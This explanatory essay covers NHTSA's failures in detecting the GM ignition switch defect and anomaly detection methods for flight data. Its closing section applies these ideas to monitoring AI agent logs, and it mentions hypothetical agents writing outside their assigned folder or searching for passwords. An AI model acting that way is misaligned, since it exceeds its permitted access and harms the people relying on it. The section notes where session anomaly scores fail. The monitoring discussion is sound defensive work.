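In some General Motors cars built from 2003, a knee against the key ring could turn off the ignition while the car was moving. This disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had an early warning system for such defects. A 2000 law requires manufacturers to send the agency quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports, along with documents on deaths, injuries and some technical faults. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) is an audit of how this system and NHTSA's own file of consumer complaints failed.

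The first weakness was how defect data was coded. Manufacturers had 24 codes for vehicles with more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA gave them little guidance. Documents about the ignition switch ended up under unrelated codes.

| Document | What it described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, 2003 | Engine shut off three times when a knee hit the keys | Headlight switch, and "unknown or other" |
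| GM field report, 2005 | Car stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| GM field report, 2007 | Ignition turned off when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| GM service bulletin, 2006 | Key turned by accident, with loss of electrical systems | Steering |

Scattering reports in this way can hide a spike. If a code normally gets 10 reports a month, its three-sigma limit is about 19.5. A defect that adds 20 reports in a month would raise the count to 30 under one code and set off an alarm. If those reports were spread evenly over four such codes, each count would rise only to 15 and no alarm would go off.

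The statistical screening was also poor. NHTSA ran several tests on the counts, but it hadn't worked out what results to expect if there were no defects, so staff couldn't tell a real trend from chance variation. The staff who interpreted the results told auditors that they had no training in statistics. One test gave different answers when staff ran it repeatedly on the same data, and managers didn't see this as a problem.

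In 2012, GM began sending most of its documents to NHTSA as .docx files, which the agency's screening software couldn't open. Staff noticed only after the ignition switch recall. They had read only one of the 13 field reports from 2012 and 2013 that may have involved the switch.

Too few people sorted the consumer complaints. By 2014, one employee screened about 330 a day, spent seconds on each, and forwarded about 10 percent. He forwarded only 27 of the 926 complaints made about the cars GM later recalled in the last year or so before the recall.

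### Warnings that staff explained away

The system still raised an alarm. In March 2007, an analyst reported a trend of air bags failing to deploy in the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected models. That September, a screener proposed an investigation, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November and didn't record why. Staff later told auditors that the panel had blamed the failures on drivers not wearing seat belts and on cars leaving the road.

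A comparison with other cars also misled them. An air bag investigator argued that the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, another affected model, drew air bag complaints about as often as similar vehicles did. In 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th of 22 vehicles for such complaints, but fourth for deaths involving air bags and second for injuries. Checking deaths and injuries separately from complaints would have made the Cobalt look much worse.

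NHTSA already had the actual cause in its files. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash had concluded that the key was probably in the "accessory" position, which kept the air bags from deploying. He had also found five similar complaints on NHTSA's website. Two NHTSA employees read his report in 2007, but neither mentioned his conclusion about the key in their notes.

After the panel's decision, a senior official called the proposal "one we want to jump on". The screener who was supposed to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. An AI company's "monitored" alarms could be neglected in the same way if the company doesn't assign each one to a named person with a review date.

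NHTSA also preferred to investigate cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70 percent of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. The agency achieved this high positive predictive value partly by declining uncertain cases. One manager feared that investigations without recalls would damage the agency's credibility with manufacturers. Screeners learned what the panel tended to reject, and one didn't propose investigating hoods that flew open on the road because similar proposals had failed.

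The audit examined a defect that was already well known, which makes the clues look more obvious than they were at the time. NHTSA replied that eight screeners, four analysts and 16 investigators had received 1.6 million records in ten years, and that its investigations had led to 1,889 recalls. Understaffing may explain why complaints went unread, but not why people who read the trooper's report missed its main point.

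### What changed at NHTSA

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. Crash investigators now had to attend panel meetings, and the agency promised to record each decision and follow up every early warning report of a death. It also said that staff would look for cases in which a fault in one part of a car caused a symptom in another, because they had missed such a connection between the ignition and the air bags.

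NHTSA had failed to keep similar promises before. In 2011, auditors asked the agency to assess how many staff its defects office needed, and it delivered the assessment in April 2015. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the office had written a training plan for investigators but hadn't carried it out.

### Flight data: fixed limits and unusual flights

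Airlines have much more data to search, because a modern aircraft records tens to thousands of measurements throughout every flight. Many airlines analyze these measurements afterward. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (2020) explains that airlines mainly use **exceedance detection**, which flags a flight when a measurement breaks a fixed rule, such as a maximum rate of descent close to the ground.

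Fixed limits are easy to understand, but they catch only problems that someone has thought of. A flight can stay within every limit and still be unusual, perhaps because the crew extended the flaps and landing gear in an odd order. In 2010, NASA researchers published a method called Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection (MKAD) to find such flights.

A kernel is a formula that measures how similar two things are. MKAD uses separate kernels for continuous readings, such as speed and altitude, and for the positions of cockpit switches, then combines them:

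K = η₁ × (similarity of readings) + η₂ × (similarity of switch positions)

The weights η₁ and η₂ add up to 1. One way to compare switches is to find the longest series of changes that two flights share in the same order. If one crew operates four switches in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order A, C, B, D, the longest shared series has three of the four steps, so the similarity is 3/4. If the flights' readings have a similarity of 0.95 and the weights are equal, the combined similarity is 0.85. The method then draws a boundary around most past flights and flags those outside it.

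The result depends on the weights. *Localized Multiple Kernel Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that MKAD applies the same weights to every flight and proposes weights that vary with the data. Other methods first sort flights into clusters, because there is more than one normal way to fly an approach.

### What experts made of the flagged flights

*Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) compared MKAD with two other methods on 20,000 flights from a partner airline. It analyzed each flight from 10,000 feet down to touchdown, the phase that usually has the highest accident rates. Each method ranked the flights, and experts checked the findings among the top 100. They confirmed some that an airline would want to know about, such as aircraft that strayed from the glide slope, the standard descent path to the runway.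 Unusual switch changes accounted for 11 of the 100 flights on one list and 15 on another.

This is evidence that the methods can find unusual flying without a rule for it. But nobody had a list of all the unsafe flights among the 20,000, so the number the methods missed is unknown. A ranking also has no false alarm rate, because it produces a top 100 even in a month when every flight is safe. The airline still has to decide how far down the list its experts should read.

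Many anomalies turn out to be errors in the data. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020) describes anomalies in flight tracks caused by missing data and noisy altitude and speed readings. One flight had no takeoff roll and landed after five minutes. Experts thought another aircraft may have been testing its transponder at a service facility. Some tracks that looked risky mainly showed that the software needed to process helicopter data differently.

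### Where agent logs resemble flight records

An AI agent's log has the same two kinds of data as a flight record. Running time and token use are continuous measurements, and tool calls form a sequence, as a crew's switch changes do. A company could therefore set alarms for breaches of fixed limits, such as an agent writing outside its assigned folder, and also compare whole sessions to find unusual ones.

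The comparison works best for agents that repeat one task, such as processing refunds. Flights are similar to one another because pilots follow standard procedures. The 18 switch settings in the 20,000-flight study could form 262,144 combinations, but only a small number occur in practice. Refund sessions might be almost as similar, so an agent that searched for passwords during one would stand out. A general research agent does something different in almost every session, so its anomaly scores would mostly measure how unusual its assignments were.
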